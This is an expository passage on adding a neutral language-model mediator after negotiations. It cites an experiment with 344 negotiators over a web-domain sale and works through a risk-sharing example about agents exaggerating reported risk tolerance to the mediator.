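Another option is to keep separate agents and add a neutral one after they reach an agreement. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, tested this with 344 people who negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web domain. In half of the experiment, a language model then interviewed the buyer and seller separately, in confidence, and proposed a new agreement. This replaced the original only if both people accepted it.

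Both sides accepted the proposal in 65 of 75 pairs. The proposals left the price unchanged in 73 pairs and added terms that people had rarely thought to include, such as when to pay and who would handle the transfer. People with a mediator rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for people without one. Some of this difference may come from the extra attention people received in the interview, which the comparison group didn't have. The ratings also don't measure whether the new terms would have been valuable later.

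The timing matters because people hide information that could weaken their bargaining position. A buyer who urgently needs the domain for a product launch won't say so while the price is still being negotiated. Once it is settled, she can reveal the deadline without risking a higher price, and may find the seller also wants to finish quickly.

A mediator could use the same method to share risk. Ana's and Ben's agents might first agree to split the stall's profit equally. Each would then confidentially tell the mediator its principal's risk tolerance, and the mediator would propose the 25% and 75% shares with a payment from Ben. If both agents copy their principals accurately, neither will accept a proposal that makes its principal worse off. If the agents are assigned risk attitudes instead, both might accept a trade that harms the people they represent.

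However, risk tolerance remains useful bargaining information after the first deal, because the mediator has to set a new payment. Suppose it uses the reported tolerances to divide the gain equally. If Ana's agent reports hers honestly, her certainty equivalent rises from 45 to 45.8. If her agent claims a tolerance of 15 instead of 10, she takes a third of the risk, Ben pays her 15.1, and her certainty equivalent rises to 46.2. Ben's falls from 49.2 to 48.6, and the pair's total falls slightly too. The mediator could reduce the incentive to exaggerate by estimating each principal's tolerance from her past choices instead of asking her agent.

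A mediator who arrives after a deal also can't help pairs that never reach one, like those that failed to agree over a risky sum in the experiment by Embrey and colleagues. To help them, the mediator would have to join the talks before they collapsed, when both sides still had reason to hide what they would accept.
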